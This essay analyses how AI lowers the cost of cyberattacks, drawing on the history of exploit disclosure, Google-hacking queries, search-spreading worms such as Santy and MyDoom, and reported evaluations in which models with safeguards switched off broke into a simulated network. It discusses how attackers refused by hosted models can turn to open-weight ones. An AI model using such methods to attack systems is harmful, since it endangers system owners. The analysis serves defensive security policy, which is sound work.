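# What search engines' handling of exploit discoverability teaches about AI cyber uplift

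## Finding a target, finding a flaw and having the skill to attack

Search engines index whatever their crawling programs can reach, which has always included things their owners didn't want strangers to find, such as login pages for company systems, sites running outdated software, and files of passwords saved in the wrong folder. Attackers were exploiting this by 2004, when the Santy worm, a self-spreading program, picked its victims by querying Google. Later, device search engines such as Shodan and Censys began scanning the internet and listing the machines that respond, from webcams to factory controllers. Search companies blocked some queries and removed some pages, security researchers agreed on rules about when to publish a flaw, and governments pressed owners to fix their systems or take them offline.

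In 2005 an attacker could find a target in seconds but still had to know how to break in. By late 2026 an AI system built on a large language model can supply much of that knowledge and carry out long stretches of an attack itself. Now that skill is easy to come by as well, whether a measure devised against easy searching still helps depends on which part of an attack it makes harder.

### The steps of an attack

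A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, and an *exploit* is code or a procedure that uses one. The glossary to *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a May 2025 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, defines both terms similarly and reserves *zero-day* for a flaw that has no fix yet. An *exposed system* is a computer or device that anyone on the internet can reach, whether or not its owner intended that. Exposure alone does no harm (every public website is exposed), and attackers may never reach a badly flawed machine on a closed network. The danger arises when a system is both exposed and vulnerable and a stranger can tell. *Discoverability* is how easily a stranger can find such a system, or an exploit for it.

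Analysts often divide an attack into seven stages, using a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Five steps are enough for thinking about the resources an attack takes. The attacker finds a target, learns of a flaw in it, obtains an exploit, runs the exploit, and profits from the access.

Web search makes it easy to find websites, and it also turns up descriptions of flaws and sometimes the exploit code. Device search covers machines that have no web page worth indexing. It also helps a person identify flaws, because a listing may name the product and its software version. *When will my PLC support Mirai?* (Dodson, Beresford and Thomas, 2020) includes a sample record for an industrial controller with its manufacturer, model and firmware version, which is most of what a person needs to look up its known flaws.

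Attackers who use a published exploit don't have to write their own. The standard example is Mirai, malware that at its peak had infected an estimated 600,000 routers, webcams and similar devices. After someone posted its source code on a hacking forum, people who could not have written it used it to build their own networks of hijacked devices. Dodson and colleagues believe most cybercriminals work this way, using tools made by more skilled people.

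AI can help with every step. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. People had asked for help with looking up known flaws, researching a target's infrastructure, writing malicious scripts, making fraudulent emails more persuasive and picking out sensitive documents from large stores of data. Without AI, the same people would have typed much of this into a search engine. The researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges, and concluded that AI mostly gave attackers speed and scale.

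Those results are now out of date. On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened, simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The institute had not planted a way in, but it had switched off the models' safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, the NCSC's May 2025 forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 now looks doubtful.

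Profiting from the access is probably the step where AI helps least. Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they notice them, so a thief with a stolen password needs a "money mule" to send the funds on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. He argues that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft, while stolen passwords are so plentiful that they sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar.

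### Cyber uplift, and who controls the AI

*Cyber uplift* is how much access to an AI system increases what an attacker can do, or reduces the money or effort needed to do it. Rodriguez and colleagues separate capability uplift, which lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) combines the two by multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts each makes, then dividing the result with AI by the result without it. If AI tripled the number of attackers and doubled the attempts each made, this "volume uplift" would be six. The figure without AI is easy to get wrong because a person without AI still has a search engine. Experiments from 2024 onwards have tried to measure what AI adds to search.

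Who can intervene depends on where the AI runs. A *hosted model* runs on its maker's servers, so the maker can see requests and refuse them. Anyone can download and run the files of an *open-weight model*, and its maker can't see how it is used or withdraw it. A web search engine is like a hosted model, and Google could block Santy's queries because they all passed through Google's machines.

### What an attack costs

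Suppose an attacker goes after N targets with the same method. The attack pays if

N × (q·v − f − a) > K

where q is the chance of success against any one target, v the payoff from a success, f the cost of finding a target and a the cost of an attempt. K is the one-off cost of skill and tools, which stays the same however many targets follow. The part in brackets is the average profit per target before K.

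This closely resembles Herley's condition that an attacker's average gain, counting failed attacks, must exceed his cost, including the cost of finding victims. Herley treats that search as a serious expense because good targets are hard to identify. If one potential victim in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, he needs a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among good targets than among the rest. Such signs are rare, but a device search engine that lists software versions sells something close to one.

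Some numbers make the formula easier to follow. All of them are invented. The payoff v is $100 and an attempt costs $1 throughout.

| Situation | q | f | K | Profit per target before K | Pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search engine, no AI | 0.1 | $12 | $8,000 | −$3 | never |
| Search engine | 0.1 | $1 | $8,000 | $8 | 1,000 targets |
| Search engine and AI | 0.1 | $1 | $80 | $8 | 10 targets |
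| Search engine, AI and fixes | 0.02 | $1 | $80 | $0 | never |

Without a search engine, the attacker loses $3 on every target, so he would lose money even if skill were free. Once search has cut f to $1, he makes a profit of $8 per target and recovers the $8,000 he spent on learning and tools (K) after 1,000 targets. AI then cuts K to $80, and he breaks even after 10. If owners now install fixes until only one attempt in fifty works, the average attempt brings in $2 and costs $2, so he never recovers the $80, however many targets he attacks.

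K determines only how many targets the attacker needs. Once K is close to zero, the per-target terms are all that can stop the attack.

A high K gave considerable protection in the past because the number of targets is always limited. Dodson and colleagues counted about 100,000 industrial control devices that anyone could find through Shodan and Censys. They tracked about a tenth of them for four years, and fewer than a quarter of those ever received a software update. Yet criminals mostly left the devices alone. Dodson and colleagues suggest this is partly because the barrier to entry is high and the devices are fragmented. In the formula, 100,000 devices of many different kinds amount to many small Ns, each with its own K. A fall in K removes that protection even if the devices themselves don't change.

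Murphy and Stone (2025) make the same point about ordinary companies in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. They argue that attacks were scarce because trained attackers were scarce, even though many firms were vulnerable. Many badly defended firms had never been worth an attacker's time.

Real figures for the formula are scarce, but a 2025 experiment on smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, supplies some. Anthropic used an agent, an AI system that plans and carries out many steps with software tools, running on OpenAI's GPT-5. According to CryptoSlate's *AI agents spend just $1.22 to shatter smart contract security*, the agent scanned 2,849 contracts at about $1.22 each. It found two zero-days, and Anthropic put the value of the exploits at $3,694 and the cost of using the model at $3,476. So q was about 0.0007, v about $1,850, and f and a together $1.22.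 Even with a success rate below one in a thousand, that leaves a profit of about 8 cents per contract. This excludes K, here the cost of building the agent. The thefts were also simulated, so the experiment did not test whether a thief could have kept the money. GPT-5 is well behind the models of late 2026.

### Where each response acts

Delisting (removing an item from search results or a hosting site, though copies may remain online) raises f, and so does blocking a query. In the invented example, f would have to rise above $9 to stop the attack. The attacker will use the cheapest way of searching, so one company's block can raise f only to the cost of using the next-best search engine.

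Researchers who withhold an exploit raise K, and so do AI companies whose models refuse to write one. A similar ceiling applies to refusals, because an attacker refused by a hosted model can switch to the best open-weight model he can run. The refusal raises K only by what it costs him to make up the difference between the two models. If that costs $8,000, the refusal roughly restores the old break-even point of 1,000 targets. If it costs $80, he needs 20 targets where he needed 10. The effect of a refusal therefore depends heavily on the gap between the models, which changes with every new open-weight release.

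Patching a machine lowers q, and disconnecting it lowers q to zero for attackers on the internet. Both work regardless of the attacker's tools, so they carry over to AI more readily than anything a search company did to its results. But they need owners to act, and owners are slow. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that when the NCSC responded to the institute's test in December 2026, it advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours.

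### What the formula leaves out

The worked example assumes that AI changes only K, which is too favorable to the defender. Murphy and Stone expect AI to sort through scan data for targets, which lowers f, and to run attacks with little supervision, which lowers a. They also expect it to turn a published description of a flaw into a working exploit before slow owners patch, which raises q. The risk of arrest, which can be counted as part of a, may also fall, because investigators identify attackers partly by human habits such as working hours and reused code.

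If f and a both drop to ten cents, the patched systems in the last row of the table, where q is 0.02, yield $1.80 each, and the attack pays again once there are 45 targets. Fixes would have to bring q down to 0.002 to stop it. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) derives the general rule that attacks stop paying only when defenders block more than 1 − c/b of them, where c is the cost of an attack and b is the benefit of a successful one. With a benefit of $100, that share is 98% when an attack costs $2 and 99.8% when it costs 20 cents. So only the per-target terms can still stop the attack, but they may not be enough.

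*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a formal model in which an attacker's AI both directly raises the chance of a breach and weakens the defences already in place. In this model, the more defences there are to weaken, the more an attacker gains by investing in AI.

AI lowers K, but it also raises a, because each attempt uses paid computing time, and this offsets part of the saving. The quickest successful run against the institute's simulated network cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9. At that price, an attack with a one-in-ten chance of winning $100 would lose money on average, but the expense is negligible when the target is a firm that might pay a $100,000 ransom. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* similarly argues that human attackers must choose victims of above-average value because each victim takes effort.

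Attacks have not multiplied, although they should have if K has fallen this far. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported in November 2026 that experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in flaws that software makers were finding. The NCSC's head expected one within months. Nothing published so far settles why the rise has not come. Criminals may be slow to change their tools, although *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that they adopt cheap automation quickly even when it is unreliable, as they did with phishing kits. Refusals by the strongest hosted models may be keeping K high for now, or the bottleneck may have moved to turning access into money.

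Finally, many attackers are not seeking profit. The NCSC's head said in Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* that three-quarters of the attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure over the year to mid-2026 could be traced to hostile states. WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware attack that investigators attributed to North Korea, did more than $4 billion of damage and, by Murphy and Stone's account, collected about $250,000. For states, vandals and people with a cause, v is something other than money and is hard to estimate. A success rate of one in fifty, at which the criminal in the example loses money, may be enough for a state that wants to attack one particular hospital or power company and has the resources to keep trying.

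## 1993 to 2021: when researchers publish a flaw and the code that exploits it

Security researchers published many of the flaw descriptions and exploits that a web search returns, because they believed publication made software safer. For almost thirty years, they argued with software makers, and later with code-hosting sites, about how much to publish and when.

### Bugtraq and the end of quiet reporting

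In the late 1980s, someone who found a flaw usually told only the software's maker. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), founded in 1988 at Carnegie Mellon University, became a clearinghouse for these reports, checking each one, alerting the maker and publishing the details once a fix was ready. Schneier (2001) recalled in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* that makers had no reason to hurry, since nothing would be published until they fixed the flaw. Many flaws went unfixed for years, and some companies threatened researchers who wanted to publish their findings.

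Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993, let people publish flaws without the software makers' approval. Its welcome message to new subscribers described the list as a place for detailed discussion of what security holes existed in Unix, an operating system common on servers, and how to exploit and fix them (Bugtraq, 1995). A year later, *Usage guidelines for BUGTRAQ*, by the list's moderator, Aleph One (1996), went further and listed "exploit programs" among the things members should post. Researchers used the term *full disclosure* for publishing everything known about a flaw to everyone at once, often with working code.

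### SATAN

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, or SATAN, free on the internet. An administrator could use it to scan a network and get a list of known flaws, with advice on fixing them. *What SATAN Is* (1995) explains that the program reported problems without exploiting them. But a stranger could use it to scan the same network. *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet* (Brown, 1995) quoted an industry newspaper that likened the release to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". Farmer lost his job at the computer maker Silicon Graphics over the release.

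Every flaw SATAN looked for was already public, but Brown pointed out that the information had been hard to collect, so in practice only dedicated administrators had it. CERT/CC (1995) warned that an easy-to-use tool for finding old flaws increased the threat to sites that had not fixed them. In the cost formula, SATAN lowered f, the cost of finding a target, and some of K, the one-off cost of skill and tools. Venema and Farmer admitted that SATAN was a "two-edged sword" but said intruders already had more capable tools. People had much the same argument in 2018 over AutoSploit, a program that ran ready-made exploits against machines listed on Shodan.

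The predicted wave of break-ins did not come. Two days after SATAN's release, Klaus (1995), in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, asked Bugtraq's readers whether they were all still there. He thought most hackers would find SATAN too much trouble, since it needed 32 megabytes of memory and several other packages, though he made a rival scanner and had an interest in saying this. Incidents reported to CERT/CC had grown by 75% in 1994, from 1,334 to 2,341. They grew by only 3% in 1995, to 2,412, according to CERT/CC's *CERT Coordination Center Statistics*. Howard (1997), in *An Analysis of Security Incidents on the Internet 1989-1995*, rebuilt the count from CERT/CC's records and found a slight fall in 1995.

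These figures make a catastrophe unlikely, but they could easily miss a moderate rise. CERT/CC thought growth had slowed partly because victims were reporting to newer response teams or handling incidents themselves, and partly because its staff had got better at recognising several reports as one large incident. Howard found scanners such as SATAN in just 111 of 4,299 incidents, but only 18% of the records mention any tool, so the true number was probably higher.

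It is also doubtful that SATAN helped defenders. In late 1996 Farmer used it to survey about 2,200 computers (*Shall We Dust Moscow?*, 1996). His *Conclusions and Recommendations* reports that 65% of 1,734 prominent sites, including banks and newspapers, had potentially serious flaws, compared with 33% of 469 computers picked at random. He judged that an intruder could break into nearly a third of the prominent sites with a few commands or a published program. Farmer called these figures upper limits because he did not break into anything to confirm them. He received three e-mails about the probes, according to his *Testing methodology*. There was no earlier survey for comparison, so security may have been worse before SATAN. But twenty months after its release, many owners had not used this free tool to find flaws that a stranger could find with it.

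### The 45-day rule and "information anarchy"

In October 2000 CERT/CC announced on Bugtraq that it would no longer wait for makers to release patches (CERT/CC, 2000). It would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, with exceptions for cases such as flaws that attackers were already using. Government Technology reported that CERT/CC would still not publish exploits. The policy was an early form of *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the maker first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets the deadline at 45 days.

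A run of worms in 2001 reopened the argument. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, blamed researchers for arming the people who wrote them. He wanted researchers to go on describing flaws, the damage they could do and the available fixes. He objected to step-by-step instructions for exploiting them, which he said let "even relative novices" build destructive malware. He argued that administrators did not need to know how a flaw worked in order to install the patch.

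Supporters of full disclosure replied that an attacker may know about a flaw before the researcher does. Elias Levy, then Bugtraq's moderator, had already made this case in August in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil* (Levy, 2001). He pointed out that the worm Code Red grew out of an earlier worm, which exploited a Microsoft flaw whose details nobody had published. If attackers already know about a flaw, secrecy mostly keeps it from defenders. osOpinion's *Keeping Security Issues in the Open* added that without publication, luck largely determines whether an honest or a dishonest person finds a flaw first. A bulletin at least turns this into a race between the maker's security team and lone hackers.

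They also argued that makers fix flaws faster under public pressure, and that vague warnings create little pressure. Schneier gave the example of Niels Ferguson, who found a weakness in Intel's video encryption but withheld the details because he feared prosecution. Intel dismissed his finding as "theoretical", and buyers had no way to tell who was right.

They also argued that defenders need the details for testing. Schneier thought demonstration code was the only way to check that a patch worked. Levy observed that few makers of scanners and intrusion detectors had updated their products to catch the unpublished flaw behind the earlier worm. This is a good answer to Culp's point about administrators, because the people who build their tools need to understand an exploit even if administrators don't.

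But publishing exploit code also carries the risk that worried Culp, which Schneier described as clearly as Culp did. Once someone has written an attack tool, Schneier wrote, anyone can use it "regardless of his skill or understanding", and copies are free to distribute. He thought the danger then rose by orders of magnitude. He agreed with Culp that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible and possibly criminal. They differed over demonstration code, which Schneier wanted researchers to publish. Demonstration code is hard to distinguish from an attack tool, since a working demonstration may need only a little polishing to become one.

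The two sides also disagreed about the facts of Code Red. Culp wrote that all five worms he named used the techniques researchers had published, and that some copied file names and code exactly. Levy wrote that Code Red attacked in a different and more sophisticated way than the security firm eEye had described. He accepted that the announcement of the flaw had triggered the worm, but thought Microsoft's own bulletin was just as likely to have done it. If the bulletin was the trigger, Culp's rule would not have prevented Code Red, because he wanted bulletins to continue.

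Culp's argument about patches was stronger. Patches had been available before each of the worms appeared, in some cases for as much as a year, but few system owners had installed them. Full disclosure was supposed to push makers into releasing fixes, and here the makers had already done so.

No one could impose restraint on the whole field. In July 2002 Len Rose founded a mailing list called Full-Disclosure. Its announcement, *New security mailing list.. full-disclosure* (2002), said that Bugtraq had changed for the worse and offered "unfettered, and unmoderated discussions". A researcher turned away by one list could post to another, much as a searcher blocked by one search engine can try another.

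### Why secrecy protects a pit better than a program

The law professor Peter Swire tried to work out when each side is right in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). He first asked how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Secrecy makes sense for military plans because disclosure would help the enemy a lot and one's own side very little. Advocates of open-source software expect the reverse, that many outsiders will find and repair flaws while attackers learn little they could not have discovered anyway. The difficult cases are those in which disclosure helps both attackers and defenders a lot.

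Swire then listed five factors that affect how long a hidden defence stays hidden: how well it stops a first attack, how many attacks there are, how much attackers learn from each attempt, how readily they tell each other, and how well defenders can change the defence before the next attempt. A pit covered with leaves works well against the first intruder, who falls in and may never get to warn anyone. Someone attacking a program can fail thousands of times with almost no consequences, study a copy at home and post what he learns to a mailing list. His discovery also works against other people who run the same program.

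Repeated attempts make a secret much harder to keep. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it. After five attempts on the pit, the secret has a 99.5% chance of remaining hidden. After 10,000 automated attempts on a program, the chance is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Secrecy therefore protects software much less than it protects a pit, and disclosing how the software works gives away less. Swire made an exception for secrets such as passwords and encryption keys, which are hard to discover by repeated attempts and easy to change.

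Software can do better than a pit on the fifth factor, or much worse. A maker can repair millions of copies with one patch, but only if owners install it. Where they don't, as with most of the industrial devices that Dodson and colleagues tracked, a published flaw helps attackers for as long as the device stays online and, in Swire's comparison, hardly helps defenders.

### Project Zero's deadline

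Google founded Project Zero in 2014 to look for unknown flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. The team gave software makers 90 days to fix a flaw and then published the technical details, usually with demonstration code. In January 2015 it published details of a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release a patch, despite Microsoft's request to wait. Microsoft replied that the decision looked less like principle than a "gotcha", and that customers might suffer as a result.

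A month later the team added a grace period. If a maker missed the deadline but had scheduled a patch for the next 14 days, Project Zero would wait for it. *Feedback and data-driven updates to Google's disclosure policy* (2015), the post that announced the change, reported that makers had fixed 85% of 154 flaws within 90 days. For the 73 flaws reported and fixed since October 2014, the share was 95%. These figures leave out flaws that nobody had fixed yet, so they make the policy look somewhat more effective than it was. There was also no comparison group, and makers may have given priority to anything Google reported. Still, the figures suggest that the threat of publication can get makers to patch a flaw before it is published, which avoids much of the harm Culp described.

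A deadline for software makers to fix a flaw doesn't make users install the fix sooner. At first, Project Zero often published a flaw's details soon after the patch came out, before many users had installed it. In 2020 the team began holding back details for the full 90 days even when a fix arrived early. In April 2021 it went further and began waiting 30 days after the patch if the maker fixed the flaw within 90 days. For flaws that attackers were already exploiting, the maker had seven days to release a fix, with the same 30-day delay if it met that deadline. If it missed the deadline and had no extension, Project Zero published the details immediately.

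The extra month gives owners time to install the patch before instructions for attacking unpatched systems become public. It helps less against an attacker who can work out what the patch fixed by comparing the old and new versions of the program. In 2021 that still took considerable skill, which AI has since made easier to obtain.

### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

Researchers use the deadlines to decide when to publish, but a hosting site also has to decide what to leave up. On 2 March 2021 Microsoft released emergency patches for its Exchange e-mail server, which attackers were already breaking into. Eight days later the researcher Nguyen Jang posted demonstration code for the attack on GitHub, the code-sharing site that Microsoft owns. GitHub took it down within hours, citing its rules against exploit code for recently disclosed flaws that attackers are actively using.

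Some researchers accused Microsoft of suppressing work that embarrassed it, and pointed out that a patch existed. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who had stopped the WannaCry outbreak, disagreed, saying it was reckless to release a complete attack while more than 50,000 Exchange servers were still unpatched. Each side was right about part of the 2001 argument. Professional attackers clearly knew about the flaw already, so hiding the code could only slow down everyone else. With so many servers unpatched, that delay may have been useful, but it was probably short because copies were circulating elsewhere.

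GitHub consulted its users and adopted a new policy in June 2021. The policy explicitly allows exploits and malware that people post for research, even if someone could misuse them. It forbids using the site directly in an attack, for instance to deliver malware to victims or send commands to infected machines. During widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict access to otherwise permitted code, preferably by requiring visitors to log in, with removal as a last resort. A login requirement takes code out of ordinary search results but keeps it available to researchers who know where to look. This makes exploits only slightly harder for casual attackers to find, because anyone can open an account.

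### What the studies found

Attackers sometimes know about a flaw long before anyone discloses it. For *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. These attacks had gone on for 312 days on average. They could not tell how common this is, because they could only recognise attacks on flaws that somebody eventually disclosed.

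Other studies estimated how often two people find the same flaw independently. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), studied about 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, in *Taking Stock* (2017), studied more than 4,300 publicly recorded flaws and estimated the yearly rate at 15 to 20%. For Android alone, they found 20% within 90 days. At the lower rate, only about 1.4% of flaws would be found again during a 90-day deadline, so waiting to publish seems to add little risk, but at the Android rate the risk is substantial. The two samples differ a lot, because people who hoard exploits choose flaws that others are unlikely to find, while public records are weighted towards popular products that many researchers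 examine. Neither rate measures how many of the second finders were criminals.

The best evidence on makers comes from Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang, in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, and compared how quickly makers released patches before and after a flaw became public. They found that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to appear at any given moment. Makers also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source makers were faster than others. The researchers allowed for such differences, but finders choose which flaws to publish early, and part of the effect could come from that choice, for example if they tended to publish flaws that were easy to fix.

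Schneier's "window of exposure" can be used to weigh this gain against the added danger. He pictured the danger from a flaw as a curve over time and measured the total harm by the area under it. Suppose a patch would take 100 days on average without disclosure, with the same chance of appearing each day. Disclosure would cut the average wait to 40 days, going by Arora and colleagues' estimate. Publication then reduces the harm before the patch only if the average daily danger stays below two and a half times what it would have been without disclosure.

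Publication may raise the danger by far more than that. Bilge and Dumitraş found that attacks on their 18 flaws increased by as much as 100,000 times after disclosure. But these flaws are not typical, because attackers had already built exploits for them. Some of the apparent increase may also be attacks that nobody could detect before, since security companies usually write a rule to recognise an attack after the flaw becomes known.

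Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra made a more useful comparison for policy, between flaws that researchers disclosed immediately and flaws they first reported privately. In *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2011), they used alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. After immediate disclosure, attacks began sooner and reached slightly more of the clients, but their total number was slightly lower. Their later paper, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), again found earlier and wider attacks, but no change in total volume. These findings conflict less with Bilge and Dumitraş's result than they seem to, because almost every flaw in Ransbotham and Mitra's data eventually became public, so they were measuring the effect of publishing sooner rather than of publishing at all.

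In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Telang counted attacks on honeypots, decoy computers that researchers set up to record intrusions. Attacks fell when a maker patched a flaw that was already public, but jumped and then gradually declined when it patched a secret one. Releasing a patch for a secret flaw also discloses the flaw. Even a quiet fix therefore gives attackers some information, and no study of such cases can fully separate the effect of the patch from the effect of the disclosure.

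Published exploit code strongly predicts attacks. In *Prioritization to Prediction* (2018), Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute calculated that attackers were seven times as likely to exploit a flaw if exploit code for it existed. In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci matched exploited flaws with similar ones that attackers had ignored. They found that public demonstration code predicted attacks much better than the standard severity score did, and that an exploit's appearance on a criminal market predicted them better still.

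None of this shows that the published code caused the attacks. Researchers write exploits for widespread, easily attacked products, which criminals would choose anyway, and sometimes they reconstruct an exploit from an attack already under way. This kind of data would count the Exchange flaw as an exploited flaw with published code, even though the break-ins began before the code was published. A convincing estimate would require exploits to be published almost at random, and researchers who believe publication matters are unlikely to agree to that.

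These studies also count attacks more readily than benefits to defenders. Levy's complaint about scanners that missed an unpublished flaw remains mostly anecdotal. If a company uses a public exploit to find and fix a server it forgot to patch, that doesn't appear in attack records, so the data will tend to make publication look worse than it is.

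## 2001 to 2006: web search finds vulnerable sites and Google blocks queries

Readers of a Bugtraq advisory learned which version of a program had a flaw, but not who was running it. They could often use a general search engine to find out. *Search Engines* (Heely, February 2001) called this "the ignored threat". By the end of 2004, a worm was using Google to spread without human help, and Google was refusing some searches.

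### How a search reveals a vulnerable server

Many web programs print their name and version number on the pages they produce. Web servers often do the same on error pages and on the placeholder page of a new installation. If a folder has no home page, the server may list every file in it, and a crawler that finds the list can index the files too. Once someone has published a flaw in one version of a program, any site that shows that version number is a probable target.

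Searchers can narrow their results with operators, short commands typed alongside the search words. The query *site:example.com filetype:pdf*, for instance, returns only PDF files from example.com. A reader might use it to find an annual report, and the site's administrator might use it to check for documents that shouldn't be online. An attacker looking for sites that run a flawed program leaves out the site name and searches for wording that only that program prints.

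Johnny Long, who tested clients' security for Computer Sciences Corporation, explained the method at the Black Hat security conference in July 2004. In his slides, *You found that on Google?* (Long, 2004), he starts from a published advisory, looks at the maker's online demonstration to see what the product's pages look like, then searches for similar pages. He noted that there were usually vulnerable targets, however old the flaw was.

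A search also doesn't alert the target, as Long pointed out in Route Fifty's *'Google hacking'* (2005). Farmer's survey with SATAN had prompted three e-mails, but someone searching Google sends nothing to a site until he opens or attacks it.

In November 2001, Google introduced a search by file type that covered spreadsheets, Word documents and other formats, and people were already arguing about who was to blame for the sensitive pages it found. Festa (2001), in *Google, others dig deep--maybe too deep*, reported that surprised site owners were taking such pages down. Google's spokesman, David Krane, said the "primary burden" fell on the people who had exposed the information, though Google's developers were looking for ways to catch such pages. Gary McGraw of Cigital, a software-risk company, replied that Google should have thought about misuse before launching the feature.

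Krane had a good point, because removing a page from Google leaves it open to anyone who finds it another way. Klaus, the scanner maker who had doubted SATAN's appeal to hackers, told Festa that intruders had search engines of their own. A site owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but malicious crawlers ignore it, and intruders can read it to see which folders the owner wants to hide. Still, most people who wanted to misuse a search engine didn't have their own crawler, and Google had just made their work easier.

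### The Google Hacking Database

According to *Google Hacking History*, a timeline by the security company Bishop Fox, Long began collecting revealing queries in December 2002 and renamed the collection the Google Hacking Database in October 2004. OffSec's *About The Exploit Database* puts the start in 2000, but the Bishop Fox timeline gives exact dates and quotes Long's announcement of the new name.

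Long used "googledork" for a person whose mistake turned up in such a search, and "dork" later came to mean the query itself. OffSec explains that Long wanted to make clear that this was not a "Google problem". Krane's position was more or less the same.

By July 2005 Long had more than 1,300 queries. They found login pages, firewall logs, networked printers and cameras, and servers still running with their default settings, which could include default passwords. Administrators could run them against their own sites, and makers of security tools built the queries into their products.

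The database lowered f, the effort of finding a target, for people who didn't know enough about the targeted programs to write good queries themselves but could copy them. Long told Route Fifty that he kept the catalogue "closely held" so that criminals would not build tools from it. But he also ran a public website about Google hacks, and he acknowledged that attackers already had such tools. OffSec, a security training company, took over the database in November 2010 and still maintains it, with added queries for Bing and GitHub.

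### MyDoom.O

On 26 July 2004, a worm that some companies called MyDoom.O and others MyDoom.M began arriving by e-mail, disguised as a message from a company's support staff. When someone opened the attachment, the worm collected e-mail addresses from the hard disk, as earlier versions had. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *MyDoom-O hits search engines hard* (2004), this version also searched four search engines for each address's domain, the part after the @ sign, to find more addresses at the same organisation. The worm used these searches to find more people to trick, rather than to find vulnerable servers.

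Google engineers Provos, McClain and Wang (2006) estimated in *Search Worms* that the MyDoom.O worm infected about 60,000 machines in less than eight hours. It sent 45% of its searches to Google and divided the rest among Lycos, Yahoo and AltaVista. At the peak, infected machines were attempting more than 30,000 Google queries a second.

The Washington Times (2004) described the four search engines as slow or unreachable for several hours. Google disagreed, saying in a statement that for most of its users "at no point was our site significantly impaired" (*Google Responds to MyDoom Virus Attack*, Search Engine Journal). It had temporarily cut off the most heavily infected networks, including those of "a few media outlets that write about us", which may explain some of the alarm in the press. But the Storm Center also recorded significant problems at Google and Lycos, so Google was probably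 understating the trouble. Performance began to recover that afternoon, after the search engines blocked the worm's queries (Pallatto, 2004, *MyDoom Aims Glancing Blow at Search Engines*).

Google's filter was rushed. Ketelsen (2004), in *Google?*, a message to other network operators, wrote that the filter had first seemed to refuse every search containing "mail". Google then appeared to narrow it to searches that combined "email" with a domain name. He guessed that, in the hurry, nobody had thought about innocent searches.

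The blocks protected the search engines but could only slow the worm, because an infected machine could still send copies to every address on its own disk.

### Santy

The Santy worm, which appeared on 20 December 2004, had no such fallback. It attacked phpBB, free software for running web forums, through a flaw that let a stranger run commands on the server. The worm searched Google for a page name that phpBB forums share and added random numbers so each search would return different forums. It tried its exploit on each result, and every server it took over began searching for more forums to attack.

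SANS Internet Storm Center's *Santy worm defaces websites using phpBB bug* explains that the worm did no visible damage for its first three generations, then overwrote a site's pages with a message announcing the defacement. The phpBB developers had released a fix on 18 November, a month before the outbreak, and somebody had since published exploit code. One hosting company had skipped the update because its client had an administrator and "we thought he was taking care of phpBB," according to a message quoted in *phpBB Worm* (Kurczaba, 2004).

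Google began filtering the worm's queries around midnight GMT at the end of 21 December. In *Wrapup on case Santy*, a post for the security company F-Secure, Mikko (2004) reported that the filter seemed to look for the worm's search terms together with the browser description the worm sent. Google's security team told F-Secure that a seven-hour response was "not outrageous" but that the team could and should do better. Google presumably counted the seven hours from when it learned of the worm. One forum owner's logs showed an attempted infection at 9:25 GMT on 20 December, more than 38 hours before the filter started.

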